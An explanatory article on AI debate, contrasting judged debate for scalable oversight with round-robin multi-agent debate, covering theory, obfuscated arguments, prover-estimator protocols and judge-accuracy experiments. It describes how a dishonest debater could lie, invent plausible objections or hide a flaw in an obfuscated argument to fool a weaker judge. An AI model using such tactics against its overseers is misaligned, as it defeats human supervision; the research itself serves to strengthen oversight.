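# How judge-mediated debate differs from round-robin multi-agent debate

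## Two procedures called debate

In AI research, "debate" refers to two different procedures in which language models argue over a question. In judge-mediated debate, or judged debate, models argue before a judge, either a person or another model, who decides which answer or claim is correct. In round-robin debate, several models answer the same question, read each other's answers, revise their own over a fixed number of rounds and settle on a final answer by majority vote. Judged debate began as a proposal for training AI systems more capable than the people who supervise them, while round-robin debate began as a way to get more accurate answers from existing models.

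### The problems they address

Developers train language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare a model's outputs and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. RLHF works only as far as the raters can tell good work from bad. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) distinguishes three kinds of task: those a person can demonstrate, those a person cannot perform but can recognize when a machine performs them well, such as a robot's backflip, and those where even a fully explained answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a human to detect. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives a current example of this last kind, an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in the quantitative social sciences, which even an expert would find very difficult to evaluate directly.

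Scalable oversight means methods that let a weaker supervisor reliably check or train a stronger AI system. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) say such a method produces a training signal for a highly capable AI by having a weaker judge supervise it. The supervisor need not be human, and in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) expect that developers may naturally use one generation of models to judge the next during training.

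Round-robin debate addresses a more everyday problem. Models make mistakes, and Du, Li and colleagues (2024) observed in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* that several runs of one model on the same question often produce different answers. A simple remedy is a majority vote, which takes the most frequent answer among several samples or agents. When the samples all come from one model, researchers also call this self-consistency. Round-robin debate adds a discussion before the vote. It requires only the ability to send prompts and read replies, not training or access to a model's internals. The person asking the question wants a correct answer, and nobody in the arrangement supervises anyone else.

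### One sum under both procedures

Du and colleagues illustrate their method with a school math problem. A treasure chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies, and the task is to find the total number of gems. There are 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, so the answer is 595.

Two copies of a model attempt it. Agent 2 gets 595 at once. Agent 1 treats the number of rubies as an unknown, writes the emeralds as twice the rubies less 35, tries a few values and settles on 40 rubies and a total of 225. A prompt then gives each agent the other's reply and asks for an updated response. In the second round, Agent 1 changes its count to 140 rubies but keeps part of its earlier misreading, counts 245 emeralds instead of 280, and arrives at 560. Only in the third round does it adopt 595, the answer Agent 2 has given throughout. A vote after the second round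 would have been tied. Most of the experiments in the paper used three agents and took the majority answer if they still disagreed at the end.

No step in this process checks 595 against anything outside the group. The agents converge on 595, which happens to be correct, because one of them found the other's reasoning better than its own.

In a judged debate over the same sum, one model might defend 595 and another 225, before a judge who cannot manage the whole calculation but can do a single subtraction. The first model breaks its total into 175 diamonds, 140 rubies and 280 emeralds. The second, to reach 225, has to claim 40 rubies and 10 emeralds. Both sides accept the diamonds, so the first model directs the judge to the number of rubies and asks whether 35 fewer than 175 is 140 or 40. The judge checks that one step and rules for 595. If the second model had defended 560, the two would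 have disagreed about the emeralds, and the judge would have had to double 140.

A common variant is proposer-critic debate, in which one model gives an answer and another assesses or attacks it before the judge rules on that answer. The critic doesn't need to give its own total. If the proposer answered 225, the critic would point out the miscounted rubies.

In both variants, the losing model can defend 225 to the end, because the exchange only has to produce a verdict from the judge, which becomes a reward in training. In the scheme that Kenton and colleagues used in 2026, the judge model votes eight times on each exchange. If six votes favor the proposer, the proposer receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Over many questions, such rewards should favor true answers, provided that, as Irving and colleagues conjectured, lying is harder than refuting a lie. Once trained, a model can answer without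 an opponent. Irving and colleagues noted that, at that stage, the debate can stop once the agents have stated their answers. Round-robin debate, by contrast, has to run again for every question, because its benefit comes from the discussion itself.

| | Judged debate | Round-robin debate |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Help a weaker overseer supervise or train a stronger model | Get a more accurate answer from the models at hand |
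| Who decides | A judge who stands outside the argument | The participants, by majority vote |
| What each participant is trying to do | Win the judge's verdict | Give the best answer it can after reading the others |
| May it change its answer? | Usually not; to switch is to concede | Yes; the prompt asks for an update |
| Gap between judge and debaters | Assumed: the judge knows less or is less able | None assumed: there is no separate judge |
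| Output | A verdict that can serve as a training signal | An answer |

The rule against switching goes back to the original proposal, in which an agent that changes its line of argument admits defeat and loses. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that this is unnatural in human discussion, where both sides learn from each other, but they were interested in what happens once both agents have been trained to use the best arguments available. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) formally define debate as requiring each side to keep its first answer in every round, then propose an alternative that drops the rule.

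The last row of the table needs a qualification, because many experiments on judged debate involve no training. Researchers have finished models argue and measure how often the judge is right, reasoning that accurate verdicts would make a good training signal. Kenton and colleagues describe their 2024 experiments as this kind of proxy. This is one reason readers who know the general idea of "getting AIs to debate" can easily miss that the 2018 proposal concerns training.

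### Baselines and gaps

Judge accuracy means little on its own, so experiments on judged debate usually compare it with one or both of two baselines, consultancy and direct answering. In consultancy, a single model argues unopposed for an answer, and in many versions the judge may question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) credits consultancy to Michael and colleagues (2023) and likens it to ordinary use of AI, in which a person decides whether to accept one model's answer. In direct answering, the judge answers the question without help from debaters. If the judge is equally accurate this way, the debate has not improved accuracy.

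The design of the consultancy baseline affects how impressive a win over it is. Experimenters have often assigned the consultant the correct answer half the time and a wrong one otherwise. Kenton and colleagues did this in 2024 to simulate a worst case of RLHF, in which raters cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, and conceded that it is probably a weak baseline. In open consultancy, the model chooses which answer to defend. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, prefer this version because it does not force a model to argue for an answer it would not endorse. They also use "Direct QA" in a different sense, for a test of difficulty in which a model solves the task from scratch.

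Direct answering also guards against crediting a debate for a judge's accuracy when the judge already knew the answer. To avoid the same error, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked each judge for an answer and a confidence rating before and after the debate.

Judged debate is worthwhile only if the debaters have something the judge lacks, and researchers have created this difference in two ways. One is an information gap, where the debaters can see material, such as a story, that the judge cannot. The standard example is a reading test in which the debaters quote passages and a tool checks that the quotations appear in the text. This setup allows two versions of direct answering, which *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) calls the naive judge, who has not seen the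 text, and the expert judge, who has.

When there is a capability gap, the judge and debaters see the same material, but the debaters are better at the task. The gem example has such a gap because the judge can read the whole question but cannot do the whole sum. Elasky and colleagues measured the gap by testing each model alone. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract grid puzzles, the debater Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5 percent and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5 percent. Carro and colleagues relied on general benchmark rankings. Their debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and their judges were weaker models and people with no expertise in the subject. They admit that this measure is limited, but it covers abilities such as persuasion that a single test would leave out.

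An information gap is easy to create and control, but it may be the wrong kind of difference. Kenton and colleagues argued in 2024 that superhuman systems will probably differ from people in reasoning, creativity and knowledge as well as in access to documents. Jiang and colleagues call an information gap a poor proxy for a difference in capability. When debaters hold a text that the judge has never seen, scores may rise only because the debaters delivered the relevant passage, and Elasky and colleagues suspect that this explains part of the gains in such experiments. Gains of this kind would be little evidence that debate helps a judge find the mistake in an argument that is already in full view.

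Round-robin debate has no counterpart to either gap. In *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) reviewed 141 studies of debate among AI agents and found that about four in five of the approaches ran every agent on the same model. When researchers mix strong and weak models in a round-robin, the weak one takes part as a peer with an equal vote.

### How the name came to cover both

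Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, published their proposal in 2018. They took the idea of a contest before a judge from human debate. They hoped agents would eventually debate in natural language, but the dialogue systems of the time were far from good enough. Their experiment instead used images of handwritten digits, with agents revealing individual pixels to a limited classifier.

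Du and colleagues, at MIT and Google DeepMind, posted the first version of their paper in May 2023 and called the method "multiagent debate". They were inspired by Marvin Minsky's book *The Society of Mind*. They use "debate" to mean something close to cross-checking, and their analogies involve no opponents. In one, a student works out the area of a triangle by two routes and, if the results differ, rechecks the assumptions behind each. In another, a biographer compares several sources on the same fact. They distinguished their method from the earlier 2018 proposal on the ground that humans assess the debates in that scheme.

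The newer usage spread quickly, often under the abbreviation MAD (multi-agent debate). Motger and colleagues collected 14 studies from 2023, 57 from 2024 and 70 from 2025, even though their search ended in July 2025.

### How researchers draw the line

Researchers on the oversight side now tend to state the difference explicitly. Elasky and colleagues separate judge-mediated debate from methods that use round-robin discussion and majority voting to improve factuality or reasoning, and they put "debate" in quotation marks when referring to those methods. In their 2026 paper, Kenton and colleagues distinguish debate as a training protocol with a weak judge from debate as a technique for improving answers at inference time. The 2024 paper had already made a similar distinction, adding that it studied the accuracy of a weak judge, not one as strong as the debaters.

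Papers on multi-agent debate also make this distinction. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) says that multi-agent debate serves "two related but distinct purposes", oversight and answer generation. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) treats oversight as the original purpose and the exchange of reasoning among agents as a later form, which some authors call multi-agent deliberation.

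The same papers show how easily the two procedures can be confused. Wynn and colleagues place *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs* among the oversight studies in their literature review, but their introduction cites it as evidence that multi-agent debate makes answers more truthful. Qian likewise cites the 2024 experiments of Kenton and colleagues, which score a weak judge, alongside tests of whether discussion beats sampling and voting. Motger and colleagues found no widely accepted definition of multi-agent debate. Their survey also includes the Kenton experiments, but its reference list does not include the 2018 proposal.

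The presence of a judge also doesn't establish which procedure a paper is about. In the survey, the agents decide collectively in 52.3 percent of approaches, and a designated judge decides in 39.1 percent. Many of these judges serve the same purpose as a vote, which is to turn several opinions into one good answer, and they need not be weaker than the debaters. Voting is an equally unreliable sign. Carro and colleagues ran debates before panels of three to seven judges, and some panels reached their verdict by vote, but the judges were voting as supervisors and the debaters had no say.

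## How a judged debate works and why honesty should win

### The rules of the game

In the game Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A judge reads the whole exchange and names a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum (one agent's gain is the other's loss), so each agent tries only to raise its own chance of winning.

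The agents choose which answers to defend, and both may give the same one. Unlike lawyers or tournament debaters, neither has to take a side it believes is wrong. Experimenters often remove this choice and assign one debater a false answer to test whether an honest debater beats a determined liar. Tournament debaters also lose marks for leaving an opponent's argument unanswered, but here an agent only has to expose one flaw, however many arguments its opponent has made. The judge must then rule against the opponent, even if its other arguments still sound convincing, and Irving and colleagues expected that people might need explicit instructions to do so.

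Speaking order can give one side an advantage. The agents can avoid this by speaking simultaneously, each responding only to earlier rounds, but the game may then be noisier or harder to learn. The organizers can also run the debate twice with the order reversed, or give the disadvantaged side a few extra points, as Go does for the player who moves second. A much stronger agent might also tell lies that its opponent could not refute, but it is easier to match the debaters in strength, because one model can play both sides.

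People do not have time to judge every debate in a training run, so Irving and colleagues proposed training another model to predict the human verdicts and judge most of the debates. If judging a debate is easier than taking part in one, this model can be less capable than the debaters.

### Why the truth should pay

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a liar would keep losing to an honest opponent and so would have a reason to change its strategy. Irving and colleagues therefore hope that training will lead to a Nash equilibrium, where neither agent can do better by changing only its own strategy, and that both agents will then tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

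An example with invented acceptance rates shows how the rewards are supposed to work. In a proposer-critic debate over the gem problem, the proposer answers 225 when the correct total is 595. Suppose the judge accepts 225 in 80 percent of debates if the critic raises no objection, but in only 30 percent if the critic shows that 35 fewer than 175 is 140, not 40. The proposer's reward is the acceptance rate, and the critic's is 1 minus the proposer's. Showing the error therefore raises the critic's average reward from 0.2 to 0.7.

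The proposer loses the same 0.5, so it has a reason to answer correctly. Suppose the judge accepts the right answer, 595, in 90 percent of debates, whatever the critic says. Against a competent critic, the proposer earns 0.9 for the right answer and 0.3 for the wrong one. Without a critic, it would earn 0.9 for the right answer and 0.8 for the wrong one, so training would barely favor the right answer.

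Suppose the judge cannot follow the objection and accepts 225 in 80 percent of debates whether or not the critic shows the flaw. The critic then earns 0.2 either way, so the gain of 0.5 vanishes and training no longer rewards it for finding mistakes. Training may even reward the critic for inventing them. If a false but plausible objection cut the acceptance rate for 595 from 90 to 40 percent, the critic would gain 0.5, as much as it gained from the honest objection with the better judge. The payoff rewards changing the judge's mind, so it favors true objections only to the extent that they do this more than false ones. Rewarding both agents for honesty would not solve this, because nobody has an independent measure of honesty and the two could collude.

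The claim about lying therefore depends partly on the judges, and Irving and colleagues were unsure whether people are good enough at judging. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, so a false opening statement that the judge agrees with may survive any rebuttal. Possible remedies include a majority vote of several judges, giving more weight to the better ones, and training people to judge. Judges may also have to rule on concepts they do not understand. In the paper's example, two agents dispute one line of a proof thousands of pages long. The judge has never heard of the objects involved and can check only whether the line follows from others that both agents accept. Irving and colleagues expected readers to find this unsettling, and asked whether an agent could slip in a statement that only looks logical.

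Other judgments depend on weighing many separate pieces of evidence, while a debate follows only one line of argument. One agent can summarize the evidence and let the other challenge any part of the summary, but Irving and colleagues did not know whether this works when the pieces combine in complicated ways. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) also questioned whether the claim holds for statements that are hard to fact-check, and whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are better than them at persuasion and deception. It would at least be easy to detect when a debate ends unsettled because every new statement still changes the judge's mind.

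### Narrowing to one checkable step

Even a good judge cannot read an argument of unlimited length, so the debaters have to narrow it to the part that matters. Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a vacation. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A complete comparison would also cover beaches, temperatures and every other destination, but the debaters pursue only one line of argument. The judge's opinion may change at each turn, but the last statement is still informative because Alice would have given a better reply if she had one.

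A long calculation shows how much work debate can save the judge. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below one billion. She must also state how many lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes her count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of these two counts is wrong, and Bob picks a wrong one. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about thirty splits, they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge's only other work is addition and subtraction.

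*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar process for software. One model submits a large change to a program, and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value. The coder traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes a step that calls a library. Eventually they disagree only about which version of the library is installed, which a person can check without understanding the program.

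### What the judge could decide in theory

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them, to ask how far this narrowing could expand the range of questions a judge can decide. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. This is a common standard for feasible computation. They put no limit on the debaters' computing power.

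Working alone, H can decide the problems in the class P. If a single prover can hand H a supporting document x, H can decide the problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check once someone has found them. The answer to a question q is then yes if some x makes H(q, x) accept. In a debate, Bob can respond to Alice's x with a statement y of his own, and the answer is yes only if Alice has an x that survives every possible y:

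∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, a debate between optimal players lets H decide every problem in PSPACE. PSPACE is the set of problems a computer can solve with polynomial memory, even if it needs exponential time. It contains NP, and complexity theorists believe it is much larger. It includes counting primes and working out who wins a game of Go with a limited number of moves.

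A single prover can do better than NP by answering the judge's random questions instead of handing over one document. A 1992 theorem shows that this kind of questioning also reaches all of PSPACE. However, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, note that the theorem applies only to tasks with a precise mathematical definition. It fails when the task depends on a black box, which one can query but not inspect. They model human judgment as a black box and show that competing provers can still allow efficient checking in this setting.

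A judge also needs to read very little of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must inspect, across the input and transcript, to be sure of reaching the right verdict. In its method, Alice writes down the result of every elementary operation in a computation, and then Bob points to one he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the disputed result and the two values it depends on. For a computation with about a million operations, the pointer takes 20 bits and the three values take one bit each, so the judge reads 23 bits.

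The judge's reasoning is a computation too, so Alice can write it out and let Bob look for an error in it. Using this method, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, or in the slightly larger class PSPACE/poly, by reading a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. The judge cannot read far fewer, because an answer that depends on all *n* bits of the input requires reading at least log *n* bits.

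These theorems show that a judge's limited abilities need not restrict which problems debate can solve, if the debaters play perfectly. Irving and colleagues called the PSPACE result an analogy and did not expect machine learning to solve every problem in the class.

### The 2018 image experiment

Irving and colleagues also tried the game on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The judge was an image classifier trained to recognize digits from a few random pixels of the pen stroke. It named the digit correctly 59.4 percent of the time from six pixels and 48.2 percent from four. In the debate, both agents saw the whole image. One claimed the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels. They could choose which pixels to show but could not lie about them. The judge then picked the claimed digit it rated more likely.

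The honest agent won on 88.9 percent of images with six pixels and 85.2 percent with four. The researchers played a separate game for each of the nine possible false digits and counted an image as a win for the honest agent only if it won all nine, which is harder than winning a single game between two digits. The liar had to commit to a digit in advance, which helped the honest agent. When the liar didn't have to commit and could win on any wrong guess by the judge, the honest agent's win rate fell to 74.4 percent with six pixels and 59.7 percent with four.

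The experiment shows that honesty can have an advantage under nearly ideal play, but it leaves out much of what makes debate difficult. The agents chose each pixel with a search algorithm that ran 10,000 simulations and had full access to the judge; they were not trained models. The comparison was with random pixels, so some of the improvement may come from letting an agent that knows the digit choose the pixels, even without an opponent. The agents also couldn't invent evidence, as they could in a debate in words. Irving and colleagues built a website where people could argue over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, with each debater allowed to reveal one pixel. They found lying extremely difficult, but they played only informally.

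### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on debates between people, many about physics problems. Dishonest debaters evaded questions and exploited ambiguous wording, so the researchers changed the rules to stop them. One new rule, cross-examination, suits AI debaters in particular. The organizers save a copy of a debater whenever it makes a statement, and its opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy does not know which part of the argument the debate moved on to, so it cannot adjust its answer to fit.

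They had no fix for obfuscated arguments, in which a debater splits a false claim into so many plausible steps that neither the honest debater nor the judge can find the flaw, even if both debaters know there is one. For example, suppose a very large number is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime but does not reveal its factors. A dishonest debater says the number is prime and offers two claims: it has no factor below some value X, and it has none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but cannot say which, because anyone who could reliably do so could factor the number. Splitting the ranges further does not help.

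Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could probably learn to distrust this argument, because factoring is so much harder than testing for primes. They could not see how a judge would recognize the obfuscated arguments about physics. An honest debater may also need a long argument in which every step matters, and a dishonest opponent can say it must contain a mistake somewhere. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument that one side trusts and the other says has an unknown wrong step. If the judge checks a step at random, it will almost always be correct.

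Such arguments are also easy to construct. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong, then argues that the subclaim supports the answer. After repeating this many times, the debater either ends up defending something true or has accumulated enough false assumptions to support a false conclusion.

In the payoff example, the critic lost its gain because the judge could not follow the objection. Here, the judge could follow the objection, but the critic cannot find it. The PSPACE theorem does not cover this problem because it assumes debaters have unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if debaters are limited to polynomial time, we can trust only conclusions in MA, a version of NP in which the judge can use randomness. One debater could establish roughly as much alone by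 writing out its whole argument, so debate would lose most of its theoretical advantage.

### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed the first reply with a formal guarantee, doubly-efficient debate, in 2023. In its simplest form, Alice writes out all of her reasoning in steps that a person could check. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Alice cannot hide a mistake behind unexpanded subclaims. Honest debaters need only polynomial time, and they win even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays constant however long the reasoning is.

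Another theorem covers questions on which people disagree. In the paper's example, a model reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn and excludes one study for a clear flaw in its methods. It estimates that 75 percent of people would agree about the flaw. If the opponent objects, human raters examine the study, and the model wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75 percent. The method works well only if the final result is not too sensitive to individual judgments. If a small change in each judgment's probability can change the final probability by up to K times as much, the number of human judgments needed grows with K². For a long argument in which small errors add up, K can be so large that the method saves nothing.

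The theorems also assume that the models can predict how a person would judge any step. The biggest drawback is the length of the written argument. In the software example, the coder would have to document every part of the program in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument that people can check may be too long for an AI to produce, even when one that another AI can check is short. Barnes and Christiano had already observed that, with enough computing power to check every step, each side could write out its proof and a model trained to imitate a human could look for flaws. Doubly-efficient debate saves human effort, but the models still have to work through the entire argument.

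### Allowing the critic to be uncertain

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, avoids writing everything out. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities for the subclaims instead of having to find the false one. Alice then chooses one subclaim to pursue and says whether his probability is too high or too low. She earns a reward proportional to his error, but only if she gets the direction right. This error is measured by comparing Bob's estimate with his own later estimates in the early rounds, and with a human judgment in the last round.

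Suppose Alice makes an obfuscated argument by splitting a false claim into ten subclaims that must all be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob, the honest debater, can now win without finding the mistake, by answering that one of the ten is false and that each is equally likely to be the one. He gives the original claim no chance of being true, but gives each subclaim a 90 percent chance. If Alice picks one of the nine true subclaims, Bob's probability is off by only 0.1, so she gains little. If she hides the flaw among ten more subclaims in the next round, the error shrinks to 0.01.

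A dishonest Bob can use the same move. If Alice's claim is true and so are all ten subclaims, he can still say that one of them is false. He is completely wrong about the claim but off by only 0.1 on each subclaim. The protocol therefore works only for arguments in which small errors in the subclaims can't make the conclusion badly wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable (rho-stable) if the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. When ten subclaims must all be true, ρ is 10, and it rises with every subclaim added.

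By comparison, a claim might rest on what most published studies find, with two thirds of them supporting it. A sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the supporting ones, would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. For this argument ρ is 4, however many studies there are.

An honest prover who has a stable argument and can answer all of its subclaims has a winning strategy against any estimator, however powerful. Against any dishonest prover, some estimator with comparable computing power wins on average, even if the argument is unstable. Instability therefore leads the protocol to reject some true arguments but not to accept false ones, which makes it less useful but not less safe. Mathematical proofs are an obvious example of unstable arguments, since one wrong step can ruin a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give machine-checkable proofs for mathematical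 subclaims and use debate for less precise ones.

This result has several limitations for training. The guarantee against dishonest provers holds only on average over many questions. The computing power the estimator needs grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so that number has to stay small. The right estimator also depends on the prover's strategy, which makes the solution a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then finds the best response. The proof constructs that response using the true answers, which nobody would have in practice, so it shows that a good estimator exists but not how training would find one.

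The original main theorem also contained an error in its definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected it, and the revised paper of July 2026 lists them as authors.

### Restoring the guarantee for every question

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, a 2026 paper by the same three researchers and Jonah Brown-Cohen, proposed a simpler protocol for the same class of stable problems. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states whether each is true, and both sides know in advance how the answers combine into a conclusion. Bob can then either show that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, in which case Alice loses at once, or pick a subclaim at random for the next round. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the remaining claim.

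Alice might claim that most papers in a field support a result, and list two thirds of them as evidence. If her claim is false, at least a quarter of the papers she lists don't support the result, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of finding such a paper by picking one at random. If she instead lists 50 out of 99 papers, a single bad one would overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The protocol lets him reject that argument as too sensitive to a single error.

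For other ways of combining subclaims, Bob has to work out the probability of picking each one. He gives each subclaim a weight so that any set of errors that would reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1, while keeping the sum of all the weights as small as possible. This smallest sum is the fractional block sensitivity, which serves as ρ here. If Alice's conclusion is false, her false answers form such a set. Bob can then pick subclaims in proportion to their weights and have at least a 1 in ρ chance of picking a false one, without knowing which ones are false.

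The chances multiply over successive rounds. With ρ equal to 4 and three rounds of splitting, one debate catches a false claim at least 1 time in 64. Running the debate about 300 times would catch it with 99 percent probability. If each split produced 99 subclaims, there would be about 970,000 claims to judge at the bottom level to check them all.

This protocol makes honesty a dominant strategy, the best choice whatever the other side does. Alice wins by being honest if her claim is true and she can find a stable argument for it. If her claim is false, Bob can use one fixed procedure against any strategy she chooses and, with enough repetitions, will almost certainly catch her. The guarantee applies to each individual question. The paper predicts that a dominant-strategy equilibrium will be easier to reach in training than a Stackelberg equilibrium, but its results are purely theoretical.

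They also proved that no protocol of this kind can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box. Any such protocol must make a number of queries on the order of ρ raised to the power of the number of rounds, counting both the judge's queries and those of an honest Bob. Extending debate to more sensitive arguments would therefore require some further assumption about how people judge. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) replaces the two debaters with a single prover, who can convince a judge if the computation tolerates errors in a small fraction of the human judgments, or if those judgments follow a simple algebraic pattern. The first condition is closely related to stability, but it is hard to imagine human opinion meeting the second.

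### A first attempt to train a prover and an estimator

Guan and Hou (2026) tested in *When Debate Fails* whether language models could learn to play the prover-estimator game. They used questions from QuALITY, a reading comprehension test with long passages, and gave both roles to copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model. Larger models served as the judge. The estimator learned from the judge's labels on the subclaims, which is more direct help than the protocol gives. The prover learned through reinforcement, with rewards for exposing the estimator's errors and for reaching correct answers.

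Neither model learned much in about 100 rounds of training. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent with no clear upward trend. The prover's average reward remained mostly negative, and it behaved almost the same as the original model. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50 percent even though it could see the passage.

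Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way models learn, and argue that it is not merely a result of small models. Their evidence does not establish this, because a model that cannot break a claim into relevant parts does not meet the theorem's conditions, and they acknowledge that limited computing power forced them to use small models and shallow debates. They do not regard the result as a refutation of the protocol, and they did not test obfuscated arguments. The experiment does show that a sound payoff rule is not enough for training to succeed. The models must already be able to produce coherent subclaims, and the judge's labels must be reliable enough to learn from.

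## How often judges reach the right answer

Most tests of judged debate measure the judge's accuracy without training any model. They usually offer two answers, one of them correct, so a judge who guesses is right half the time.

### Stories the judge has not read

The early tests used stories of about 5,000 words from the QuALITY dataset. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to argue for a right or a wrong answer and gave each judge 90 seconds with the story. Judges did better when they also saw passages the writers had picked out, but adding the arguments didn't help further. Neither argument responded to the other, so the researchers thought rebuttals might be needed. Later that year, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi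 and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments, but judges still did about as well without any arguments.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges could not read the story, but debaters could show them short verified quotations. The debaters were people, most of them from New York University's debate team. Judges were right in 84 percent of debates and 74 percent of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter than the consultancies. In 46 percent of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, which suggests that better debaters would raise accuracy. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate no longer did better than consultancy.

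Models were doing better by 2024. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, human judges who had not seen the story scored 60 percent alone, 78 percent with a consultant and 88 percent with two debaters. Model judges scored 48, 54 and 76 percent. The researchers made the speakers more persuasive by generating several versions of each speech and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. This made judges more accurate with debaters but less accurate with a consultant. Even good debates did not fully make up for not having the text, since a model judge that could read the story scored 92.5 percent.

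### Questions the judge can read in full

Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine tasks. Three hid an article from the judge. The other six, which included mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, hid nothing. Gemini 1.5 Pro made the arguments, and the judges ranged from the small model Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. When the researchers assigned the positions, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on both kinds of task. When an article was hidden, every judge except Gemma was also more accurate with debate than when answering directly.

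On text questions where the judge had the same information as the debaters, whether debate improved on direct answering depended on the judge. GPT-3.5 did slightly better with a debate, while Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference. Gemma did better alone, probably because it was too weak to follow the arguments. Gemini 1.5 Pro also did better alone, but it was judging copies of itself, so the debaters were no more capable than the judge. Kenton and colleagues suspected that the judges were at a disadvantage because developers tune models to answer questions but seldom to judge debates.

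Elasky and colleagues returned to visible questions in May 2026, using proposer-critic debate and newer models. Their tasks were 976 programming problems from CodeContests+, where test cases determine whether a program works, and 120 ARC-AGI-2 grid puzzles. The critic could agree with the proposer's solution, and after two rounds of speeches the judge labeled the solution correct or incorrect. The baseline was open consultancy.

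The judge's performance was measured with macro-F1, which penalizes a judge that gives the same verdict every time. For the verdict "correct", precision is the share of solutions the judge calls correct that are correct, and recall is the share of all correct solutions that the judge calls correct. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The verdict "incorrect" has its own F1, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge accepts all 100. Its accuracy is 70 percent and its F1 for "correct" is 0.82, but its F1 for "incorrect" is 0, so its macro-F1 is only 0.41.

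Debate improved macro-F1 in three of the five pairings of debater and judge. The last column shows the share of correct verdicts in which the judge checked the solution for itself.

| Debater / judge | Task | Change in macro-F1, in points | Judge checked: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
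| Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
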